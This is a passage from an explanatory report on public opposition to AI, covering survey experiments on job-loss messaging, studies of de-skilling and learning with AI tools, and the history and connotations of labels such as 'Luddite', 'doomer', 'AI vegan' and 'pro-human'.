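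In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed the last two figures as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

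The statements tended to weaken people's existing views. For example, optimists became more concerned about job losses after reading the pessimistic text. Among those willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements raised the share who chose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians had little to gain from raising the issue, because doing so moved people towards the middle and made them less willing to act. They add that nobody yet knows who the long-term winners and losers will be, so parties don't know which voters to appeal to.

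The results support only part of this conclusion. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a critic of AI would say, increased demand for intervention without clearly reducing willingness to sign. Stated willingness is also a poor measure of action, since about 43% of participants said they would sign but only about 3% did. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, and the statements no longer had a detectable effect on their policy preferences. The effects of a single text by an imaginary politician may also be a poor guide to those of a campaign that lasts for months.

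In November 2026, the winning candidates for governor in Texas and Georgia had campaigned against rapid data centre construction, contrary to the prediction that politicians would stay away from AI. Unlike the experiment's warning about jobs over the next decade, these campaigns gave residents a particular building to oppose and an official who could stop it. The exit poll in which most voters called AI and data centres an important factor does not show that fear for jobs influenced many votes, because it does not separate job losses from electricity bills or other grievances.

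An issue can become important to voters without dividing them by party, and the evidence on whether AI divides them is mixed. Democrats and Republicans differ over the pace of AI but are about equally keen on protecting workers. On jobs, the finding that AI does not split the public into two opposing camps has so far proved more accurate than the prediction about what politicians would do.

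## De-skilling and learning

A worker can keep a job and still lose the skill it once required. Critics of generative AI make three different claims about de-skilling:

- Experts lose an ability because they stop practising it. A translator who only corrects machine output may get worse at translating from scratch.
- Beginners never acquire the ability, because a machine does the exercises that would have taught them.
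- Employers redesign the work so that it needs less skill, and pay less for it. The translator may be as good as ever, but the client now buys only corrections.

Evidence for one claim about de-skilling does not establish the others. An exam can show that students learned less, but not that an employer will pay them less. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, defines it as a decline in abilities that clinicians already had.

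### Braverman and the redesign of work

The claim about redesigned work is much older than generative AI. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, set it out in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers reserve the planning of work for themselves and a few specialists, and divide the rest into simple tasks that cheaper workers can do.

Suppose a job takes two hours of skilled work, paid at $40 an hour, and six hours of routine work, paid at $15 an hour. An employer who hires one skilled person for all eight hours pays $320. Hiring the skilled person for two hours and someone else for the routine six costs $170 (2 × 40 + 6 × 15). The skilled worker still has the same skills but now gets two hours of work instead of eight.

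Braverman's critics replied that new technology also creates skilled jobs and that workers can resist the redesign of their jobs. Hollywood's writers did so with their 2023 contract.

For *Relief or displacement?* (2025), Dangol, Bowers and colleagues interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district. One planned to have an AI avatar present lessons during absences, so that the substitute teacher "can just push the play button on the video". The teacher wanted an easier way to cover absences, but a school using the same method could hire substitutes who know nothing about the subject.

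### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, and concerns software that marks possible growths on a screen during the examination. This software is not generative AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

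The fall is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in the mix of patients could also have contributed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

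| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

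Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore reflect a temporary dependence that fades once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on it, since it did not raise their detection rate even when it was on.

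Neither study is strong evidence of how using a chatbot affects a writer. The polyp software flags something a doctor still has to examine, while a chatbot can do the whole task.

### The Turkish mathematics trial

Most experiments with generative AI have tested whether beginners learn. The most cited, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, came out in 2024 and was published in a journal in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a tutor version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, and a third without AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

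During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutor version raised them by 127%. On the test, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

The tutor version largely removed the harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* stresses that pupils who used it did no better on the test than those who had practised alone, despite having done much better during practice. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about what they had learned, which would make the problem hard for them to notice. The trial tested a 2023 model at one school, on a few weeks' material.

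### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial by two researchers at Anthropic, which sells a programming agent and so had little commercial reason to publish the result. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

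The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The scores differed most on debugging, which is finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug.

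Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. Four people simply had the AI write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors; they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the code, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions.

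The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it cannot show whether the gap would have closed after a month of using Trio at work. In an early pilot of the experiment, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Participants given AI did better while they had it. Once they lost it, they did significantly worse than people who had worked unaided and were more likely to give up. Liu attributes this to their having come to expect immediate answers.

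### The MIT brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) drew the most public attention but is weaker evidence than any of these trials. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. Chatbot users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched between the chatbot and no tools, and those who had previously used the chatbot still showed reduced connectivity when writing without it.

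Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into the small experiment in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the experiment needed about 159 participants. They also found that two passages in the paper give opposite directions for one of the quotation results. The paper counts a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so fewer significant connections do not necessarily mean a less active brain.

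Even a flawless version of the experiment would not show that ChatGPT damages the brain. People who let a program write for them will naturally do less of the mental work, and may well find it harder to quote sentences they did not write. The experiment did not test whether they had learned less about the subject, which is what most teachers would want to know. Stanković and colleagues add that search engine users could quote their essays just as well as people who used no tools, so relying on an outside tool does not by itself explain the ChatGPT users' difficulty.

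### Why help can raise performance and lower learning

An exercise produces an answer and changes the person who works it out, but a teacher usually marks only the answer. Suppose a pupil has 20 algebra problems. Working alone, the pupil attempts all 20 and gets 12 right, for a mark of 60%. If the pupil instead copies 20 correct answers from a chatbot, the mark rises to 100%, but the pupil gets no practice. A tutor that gives a hint only after a failed attempt might raise the mark to 90% while the pupil still attempts all 20 problems.

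When students attempt problems themselves, they have to recall methods, choose between them and find their own mistakes, all of which strengthen memory. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, accepts in its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that students can fail to acquire skills if they use generative AI to skip this work.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) presents an economic model of a student who divides effort between research and writing. AI used as a tutor makes each minute of research more productive, so the student learns more. AI used to write the essay reduces the reward for the student's own effort, because the essay will be good either way. The student then does less research and less writing, and learns less from both. Whether AI helps overall depends on which effect is larger, so the same chatbot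 can help one student and harm another.

### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes also ran an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

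Part of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. An effect of 0.28 would move a student from the middle of a class to about the 61st percentile. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, which probably accounts for much of the difference from the Turkish result. A small minority, probably only six or seven students, had it do the work for them. Graders rated their first essays far above those of students without AI, but the group had no advantage when it wrote unaided a week later.

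Several other trials also found gains, or at least no harm. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier experiments and found an average improvement of 0.19 standard deviations. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), one of the first trials of AI-written code, found that beginners who had trained with a code generator later did about as well without it as those who had trained without one. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study.

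The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covers 7,200 students. Its many co-authors include Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who led the Turkish trial with a colleague. Lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools either at once or a term later. Many lecturers made coaches that answered a question with another question, or characters for students to interview. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations.

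This is strong evidence that AI can improve learning in applied science and mathematics courses, which made up nearly all the classes. It does not show that ordinary chatbots do so, because students in the comparison classes could presumably use them at home. The trial measured what a lecturer's own design adds. Some of the improvement may also be due to the enthusiasm of the lecturers who chose to take part.

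### Which designs protect learning

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave people the same AI tool but steered some of them towards doing more of the thinking themselves. The table shows how much better those people did on later tests than people who used the tool freely.

| Form of steering | Effect on later test scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| A fixed sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
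| Written guidance on using AI, first study | +0.22 |
| A tutor that withholds answers (the Turkish trial) | +0.18 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Written guidance, second study | No gain, though students pasted in fewer questions |
| A tutor with built-in support | No detectable difference |

These figures compare one way of using AI with another, so they do not show that steered users learned more than people without AI. In the Turkish trial, steered users did not learn more. The successful designs require users to make some effort before they get the answer, but that can be hard to enforce. A lecturer in the 19-university trial rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, and it still gave away the answers to discussion questions. Students can also switch from a tutor that withholds answers to an ordinary chatbot.

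### Homework outside the laboratory

Students can use AI to finish early at home, but not in an experiment that fixes the study time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

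College students did not speed up in this way under supervision, so they had not simply become quicker at word problems. On supervised questions about material they had already studied, their odds of a correct answer fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 75% could answer a question before, about 69% could afterwards. In unsupervised assessments, the odds rose by 85%.

Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the true fall on supervised questions could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Still, few things other than AI use would explain why students got worse at word problems under supervision and better at them without it.

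Two other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Argus* (2026) found that university students whose homework showed more signs of AI use did worse in exams, with a correlation of about −0.5 in two midterms in spring 2026. Students who were already struggling may have used AI more, which would produce the same pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked signs of AI use to slower improvement, except among those who reached elite contests.

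The trials and these records together suggest that generative AI can teach well when someone sets it up to teach, and that many unsupervised students use it to avoid practice. The evidence therefore supports the critics' claim about beginners much better for unsupervised homework than for AI in education as a whole.

### Objection in schools and universities

Some academics refuse generative AI altogether. In June 2025 Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and other researchers in the Netherlands published an open letter urging universities to stop adopting AI uncritically. They wanted a ban on its use in student assignments, like existing bans on essay-writing services. In another open letter that summer, educators from several countries pledged not to use generative AI to mark students' work or design their courses. The pledge resembles illustrators' refusal to use image generators, but a lecturer's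 choice also affects their students.

Not all teachers' organisations agree with such letters. The American Federation of Teachers, one of the largest teachers' unions in the United States, has a $23 million partnership with AI companies to train about 400,000 educators, as Dangol and colleagues note.

Students have objected too. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spring editorial in the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper: "AI cannot coexist with education — it can only degrade it". This is wrong about exam results, and several of the university's researchers helped run the 19-university trial. But the editorial also argued that schools are among the few places where people can still wrestle with ideas. Someone who values that for its own sake may still object to a tutor that raises test scores.

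At some graduation ceremonies in 2026, students booed when speakers brought up AI. The booing doesn't show why they were hostile, and many may have been thinking of jobs rather than learning, since they were about to look for work in a poor job market. Tangermann cites a Gallup poll in which only 18% of Generation Z felt hopeful about AI, down nine percentage points from a year earlier.

Teachers' private reasons for avoiding AI are often more practical than those in the open letters. Teachers in Dangol and colleagues' study gave four main reasons for limiting their use. Several had no time to learn a new tool or keep rewriting prompts. Some preferred methods that already worked. A few had cut down because of AI's water use or carbon emissions. Others feared that pupils, parents or colleagues would see using AI as cheating, and one asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

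That question is close to Braverman's concern. These teachers welcomed relief from paperwork but wanted to keep the judgement that makes teaching skilled work, so many of them edited whatever the program produced. The study cannot show how common such views are, because the district's director of educational technology sent out the invitations and nearly all of the 22 teachers already used AI. Teachers who refuse it outright are therefore largely missing.

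### Is it like the calculator?

People who favour AI in schools often point out that teachers once feared the pocket calculator. In 1986, mathematics teachers picketed a conference in Washington over its use in the early grades. That year the researchers Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. In the fourth grade, however, sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils.

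The comparison with calculators supports the view that how and when teachers use a tool can matter more than whether they allow it. Schools commonly let pupils practise with calculators but set some exams without them, and a university can do the same with chatbots. The comparison also suggests that losing a skill is sometimes acceptable, since few adults can work out a square root by hand and hardly anyone misses being able to.

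But a calculator does only one step of a problem. A pupil who reads that a car travels 150 miles in two and a half hours still has to realise that the speed is 150 divided by 2.5. A chatbot can answer the whole question and write out the reasoning. It can also write an essay or a computer program, when working out what to say or how to build the program is most of what the student is supposed to learn. The drop in study time in the ALEKS records was on word problems, which a calculator cannot solve alone.

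Calculators and chatbots also differ in reliability, though this difference is less lasting. A calculator correctly computes whatever the user types, while a chatbot can give a plausible wrong answer, so its users need enough skill to check it. In the Trio experiment, AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to catch such errors. Today's leading models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics, so the argument about reliability is weaker there, but pupils also have less reason to check the answers or do the work themselves.

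The comparison also understates what chatbots can do for learners. Unlike a calculator, a good AI tutor can explain why a pupil's method failed and set an easier problem for practice. It can do this at any hour, including for pupils whose parents could not afford a human tutor.

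## The names given to critics and the names they choose

A newspaper may use "anti-AI" to describe a teacher who wants pupils to write their own essays, a novelist who wants payment for training data and a family who do not want a data centre next door. Some critics call themselves anti-AI (a self-label), while others are called it only by journalists or opponents (an imposed label). Most of the names in this dispute also suggest why people object to AI and how much they know about it.

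| Name | Suggested motive | Suggested knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-AI | Opposition to the whole technology | Little either way |
| Luddite | Fear of change | Ignorance of machines or economics |
| Doomer | Dread of catastrophe | Often considerable, but with poor judgement |
| AI hater | Anger or spite | A closed mind |
| AI vegan | Moral purity | Little experience of the tools |
| Pro-human | Loyalty to people | Little either way |

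### "Anti-AI"

"Anti-AI" is an ordinary compound, like "anti-war", and has no known inventor. People who call themselves anti-AI mostly do so online. Members of the Reddit forum r/antiai accept the name when they join, and some users of the social network Bluesky also use it for themselves. One of them, quoted in Making Science Public's *AI veganism* (2026), wrote that being anti-AI "is a lot like being vegan", because people complain about how annoying you are. Newcomers to such groups can tell from the name that nobody will expect them to praise AI before they criticise it.

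People often apply the label "anti-AI" to campaigners with limited demands. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser "conservative anti-AI activists" in a report on a letter from more than 60 allies of President Trump. The letter asked Trump to test and approve the most powerful models before companies release them. Few people would call someone "anti-medicine" for wanting the same rule for drugs. Nolan (2026) lists a Fortune headline that called PauseAI and Stop AI "anti-AI groups". The label fits Stop AI, which proposes bans, much better than PauseAI, which proposes a pause.

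Some supporters of AI write as if its critics were a single organisation. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an "anti-AI coalition" that keeps manoeuvring to slow AI down. The letter expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI. That is a fair concern, but it doesn't apply to residents who come to a planning hearing about noise. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief's *The Rise of the Anti-AI Movement* (2026) is more careful, adding "if you can call it that" after the word "movement".

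The case for accepting the name "anti-AI" is that it is clear, fits on a placard and brings together people who would otherwise campaign separately. It also makes a campaign harder for companies to placate, because a company can satisfy a campaign against unlicensed training by paying for licences, but it cannot satisfy an anti-AI campaign without giving up its business.

The case against the name "anti-AI" is that it leaves out the grievance, so the critics' opponents can answer whichever objection they find easiest. A company can respond to an "anti-AI" novelist by talking about cancer detection, which the novelist never opposed. The name may also put off allies. Many heavy AI users who oppose a local data centre, for example, would probably not join a group called "anti-AI". Meiert (2025), in *How the Anti-AI Movement Hurts Itself (and What It Could Do Instead)*, says the critics' points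 are often important but notes that people use "AI" loosely as an umbrella term. ZNetwork, discussing the harsher phrase "anti-tech extremist", warns that once people put a critic in a category, they may stop asking whether the concern is valid.

Which argument is stronger depends on what the critic wants. Stop AI loses little by accepting the name, since it wants to ban most of the technology. An illustrator who wants an opt-in rule has more to lose, because the name suggests that no rule would satisfy the illustrator.

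### What the Luddites broke and what they spared

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in a series of raids between 1811 and 1816. They signed their letters with the name Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice near Leicester who had attacked his knitting frame with a hammer, though there is no evidence that he existed. Kevin Binfield, who edited the anthology *Writings of the Luddites*, explains in NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* that the movement had no leader but that a mysterious leader seemed more threatening.

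The raids began among framework knitters around Nottingham. They made their living by producing stockings on hand-powered frames, a type of machine more than two centuries old. They objected to employers who cut rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to knit sheets of cloth that they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. These "cut-ups" soon fell apart and damaged the trade's reputation. The knitters wanted agreed prices and an end to such practices. They first appealed to employers through letters in the local newspapers. The law banned trade unions, and most knitters could not vote.

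The raiders chose their targets carefully. In one house, according to a report from the time, they smashed four of the six frames and left the other two because their owners had not lowered wages. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. The same year, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

In Yorkshire, the Luddites were mostly croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. They broke shearing frames, which did the same job with fewer workers. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms. Power looms were the main grievance only in the north-west, though popular accounts often describe all Luddites as smashing them. The violence worsened in 1812, when armed men attacked a mill near Huddersfield and others shot dead William Horsfall, a mill owner. The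 government sent thousands of soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who told this history in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), says the Luddites hated not "the machinery itself, but the way the machinery was being used". This describes the Nottingham knitters well, since a more generous employer could have satisfied them without removing any frames. A distinction in the historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The Machine Breakers* (1952) suggests that it is less true of the others. Hobsbawm separated machine-breaking to put pressure on employers, which he called "collective bargaining by riot", from hostility to new labour-saving machines. The croppers were closer to the second, because they had reason to object to the shearing frame whoever owned it. They had asked Parliament to enforce a sixteenth-century law against the gig mill,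 another finishing machine, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809.

Critics of generative AI differ in much the same way. A screenwriter who accepts AI under a union contract resembles the knitters, and an illustrator who would refuse even an image generator trained only on licensed work resembles the croppers.

### How "Luddite" became an insult, and who has reclaimed it

Binfield thinks the workers used "Luddite" either as a name for themselves or as a term of praise, and that the authorities then adopted it. In Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, the linguist Adam Cooper says the word changed from an "in-group label" to a negative name for outsiders. Merchant blames the change on prosecutors, who portrayed the Luddites as misguided vandals, and on later business interests, who found the comparison useful.

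The wider meaning of "Luddite", a person who fears or rejects technology in general, became common only in the twentieth century. In a 1959 lecture, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", meaning that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution. Unlike the original Luddites, these intellectuals did not have wages at stake.

David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, used "Luddite" as an insult on the podcast *All-In* in 2026, calling the claim that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". His view has a serious argument behind it. Machines made cloth much cheaper and destroyed some trades, but total employment grew over the following century. Economists therefore use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving machines must cause lasting unemployment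 across the whole economy.

But the croppers were right about their own trade. By 1817, according to figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), 1,170 of Yorkshire's 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only some. An illustrator who expects to lose commissions makes a similar claim, and the later growth in total employment does not refute it. Friedberg's reply works better against people who predict mass unemployment, though they can answer that AI may eventually do far more kinds of work than a shearing frame.

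Some critics, including Merchant, proudly call themselves Luddites. In June 2026 anonymous activists in New York organised the "Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media. Student Luddite clubs are spreading, though many of their members object mainly to smartphones and social media. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) urges journalists, academics, policymakers and teachers to demand a say in how companies and governments deploy AI. In Undark, Moore and Ogbunu describe "AI Luddites" as "not so much anti-tech as pro-human".

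Critics of technology were already reclaiming the word "Luddite" by 1990, when the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published a neo-Luddite manifesto whose first principle was that neo-Luddites are not against technology. People still use the word as an insult. Anyone who adopts it has to explain what happened in Nottingham, and opponents can reply by mentioning Horsfall's murder. Other critics prefer to avoid the word, as one of the February marchers in London did.

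### "Doomer"

In the 2000s, "doomer" was internet slang for someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. It later became the name of a cartoon of a gloomy young man. In discussions of AI, it now usually means someone who thinks advanced systems may wipe out humanity.

People who want AI to develop quickly use the word "doomer" most, but some critics of AI use it too. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped create the campaign group Humans First, calls AI pessimists "doomers" in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Allen doubts that AI will lead to collective ruin, but found the pessimists' warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* is much more hostile, accusing "doomsayers" of building a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right.

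The name implies that people who warn of extinction are drawn to catastrophe and have given up hope. This describes PauseAI's members poorly, since they would have little reason to march for a treaty if they thought disaster was certain. The name rarely implies technical ignorance, as Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, has warned of extinction for years. A few people accept the word with some humour. Liron Shapira, for instance, hosts a podcast about extinction risk called *Doom Debates*.

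Many other critics do not share the fear. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described "deeply divided factions", some concerned about far-future dangers and others about the harm chatbots and deepfakes were already doing. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, objects to reasoning that draws attention away from immediate harms and towards imagined catastrophes, so calling it a doomer organisation would attribute to it a view it opposes. Alliances between critics make this kind of mislabelling easier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety campaigners have gained allies among unions and conservatives who do not necessarily share their most extreme fears.

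### "AI hater"

A "hater", in older slang, is someone who criticizes other people out of envy. Anthony Moser adopted the label in an August 2025 essay, "I Am An AI Hater", which Go Make Things' *I'm an AI hater* quotes at length. Moser complained that polite critics have to begin with disclaimers and assume that AI must be useful to someone. Moser called being a hater "a kind of integrity" because it meant being willing to disagree with rich and respected people.

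Moser has a point, since a person can hate something for good reasons and still describe it accurately. But people who call themselves haters make it easy for opponents to dismiss their reasons as a product of anger.

Some critics share Moser's reasons but decline the name. *Glorifying ignorance*, a post on hidde.blog, explains that the writer had seen disabled friends use AI in meaningful ways and did not want to "hate on" something that helped them. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026), a programmer and ecologist, calls AI "an unfolding disaster" but argues that nobody can uninvent it or boycott it out of existence. The essay addresses the "AI hater" directly as someone fighting for the same cause. Cecile reports that strangers respond to such arguments by presuming the writer is "a booster, a shill, a fascist, a fool". Critics of AI can therefore label one another, in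 this case someone who shares most of their grievances but not their remedy.

The technologist Anil Dash, quoted by Willison (2025), agreed with the substance of nearly every common criticism of AI but thought competing to be the most scathing had "done zero to slow down adoption". ChatGPT's growth since then is consistent with this, but does not show that politer criticism would have slowed adoption. An essay like Moser's may do more to encourage people who already refuse AI than to persuade those who use it.

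### "AI vegan" and other names for people who abstain

An "AI vegan" is someone who avoids AI the way a vegan avoids animal products. Making Science Public traces the phrase to a little-noticed 2022 thread on the forum Hacker News. David Joyner, an online education expert, made it widely known in July 2025 with an article in The Conversation, which gave a fuller account of people's reasons than came with any other name in this dispute. Joyner compared vegans' concerns about ethics, the environment and their own wellbeing with AI vegans' concerns about consent, AI's use of resources and its effect on critical thinking.

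Much of that was lost when newspapers took up the phrase "AI vegan". The Guardian's columnist joked that AI vegans, like ordinary vegans, would be sure to tell you about it. The Mirror called them "generative AI phobics", which presents a moral choice as an irrational fear. Euronews was more sympathetic and interviewed people who used the name.

People who avoid AI disagree about the label "AI vegan". One Bluesky user asked whether refusing pesticides would make someone a "pesticide vegan", and another thought the phrase was meant to disgust the public. Ed Winters, who campaigns for veganism, complained that the label would give people another excuse to dislike vegans.

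Making Science Public compares the phrase with "low carbon diet", an earlier metaphor for cutting emissions. It argues that both make a huge problem feel manageable by turning it into a personal choice, but draw attention away from companies and governments. A person who stops using chatbots, for example, gains no say over whether a data centre is built nearby.

The vegan metaphor can also describe people who do use AI. In *Fairly Trained launches certification for generative AI models that respect creators' rights*, Willison used "vegan models" for models trained without unlicensed copyrighted work. A musician who objects only to unlicensed training might happily use such a model, which an AI vegan would not.

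Another abstainer, whom Willison quotes, prefers "AI Amish", after the religious communities that live without much modern technology. This person accepts cars and electric light but wants to live as if it were 1980, and decided against AI agents after trying them. That experience does not fit names such as "AI phobic", which suggest that people avoid AI because they have never faced it. *Stanford, are you awake?*, a manifesto by critics at Stanford University, rejects "the charge of technophobia" and calls its criticism a demand for accountability.

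### "Pro-human"

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, brought faith groups, unions and political organisations together in New Orleans to agree on a declaration. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, announced the result on 4 March as a definition of the "pro-human movement". Its supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Individual endorsers included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Ralph Nader, a left-wing consumer campaigner.

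The declaration's 33 principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels showing when people are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for some of the worst harms. The declaration does not oppose AI as such. Max Tegmark, who helped coordinate it, said in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) that AI offered "incredible opportunities". The American Federation of Teachers supported the declaration while running a training partnership with AI companies.

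The name "pro-human" lets people with very different beliefs sign the same document. A Christian may fear that machines will usurp God's creation, while a union official may fear for members' wages. In the coalition's polling, 83% agreed with the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI. Such broad agreement is easier to get because the principle doesn't define control. Tech Policy Press points out that rules requiring human oversight may reduce people to rubber-stamping decisions they cannot evaluate. The demand for executive liability is more specific and probably more divisive.

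Humans First, which had a similar name and purpose, held its launch meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026. Allen represented Trump's supporters, and the organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, formerly prominent in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group became a conservative organisation led by Kremer. She said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that left and right could not work in one group, partly because "our lexicon is different". Allen left over the split.

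Opponents on the right also called Humans First an "astroturf" group, meaning a wealthy-backed campaign disguised as a grassroots one. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, had helped set it up and lent it money. Kremer denied being for sale. At a Humans First protest against a New Jersey data centre in July, a Transformer reporter met more than 30 people of various political loyalties. Those interviewed knew little about the organisation beyond its name. They had united over a local grievance more effectively than the organisation's leaders had worked together.

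One objection to the label "pro-human" is that it casts people who favour AI as against humans. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is fairly careful about this, accusing only "an influential fringe" of wanting to alter or replace humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, has argued that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it. But Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a supporter of the declaration, went much further than the declaration did, saying that Silicon Valley and the federal government were pursuing a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits. Few people who use AI to write emails or read medical scans want this, and at least one fierce critic of the AI industry, Cecile, is a transhumanist.

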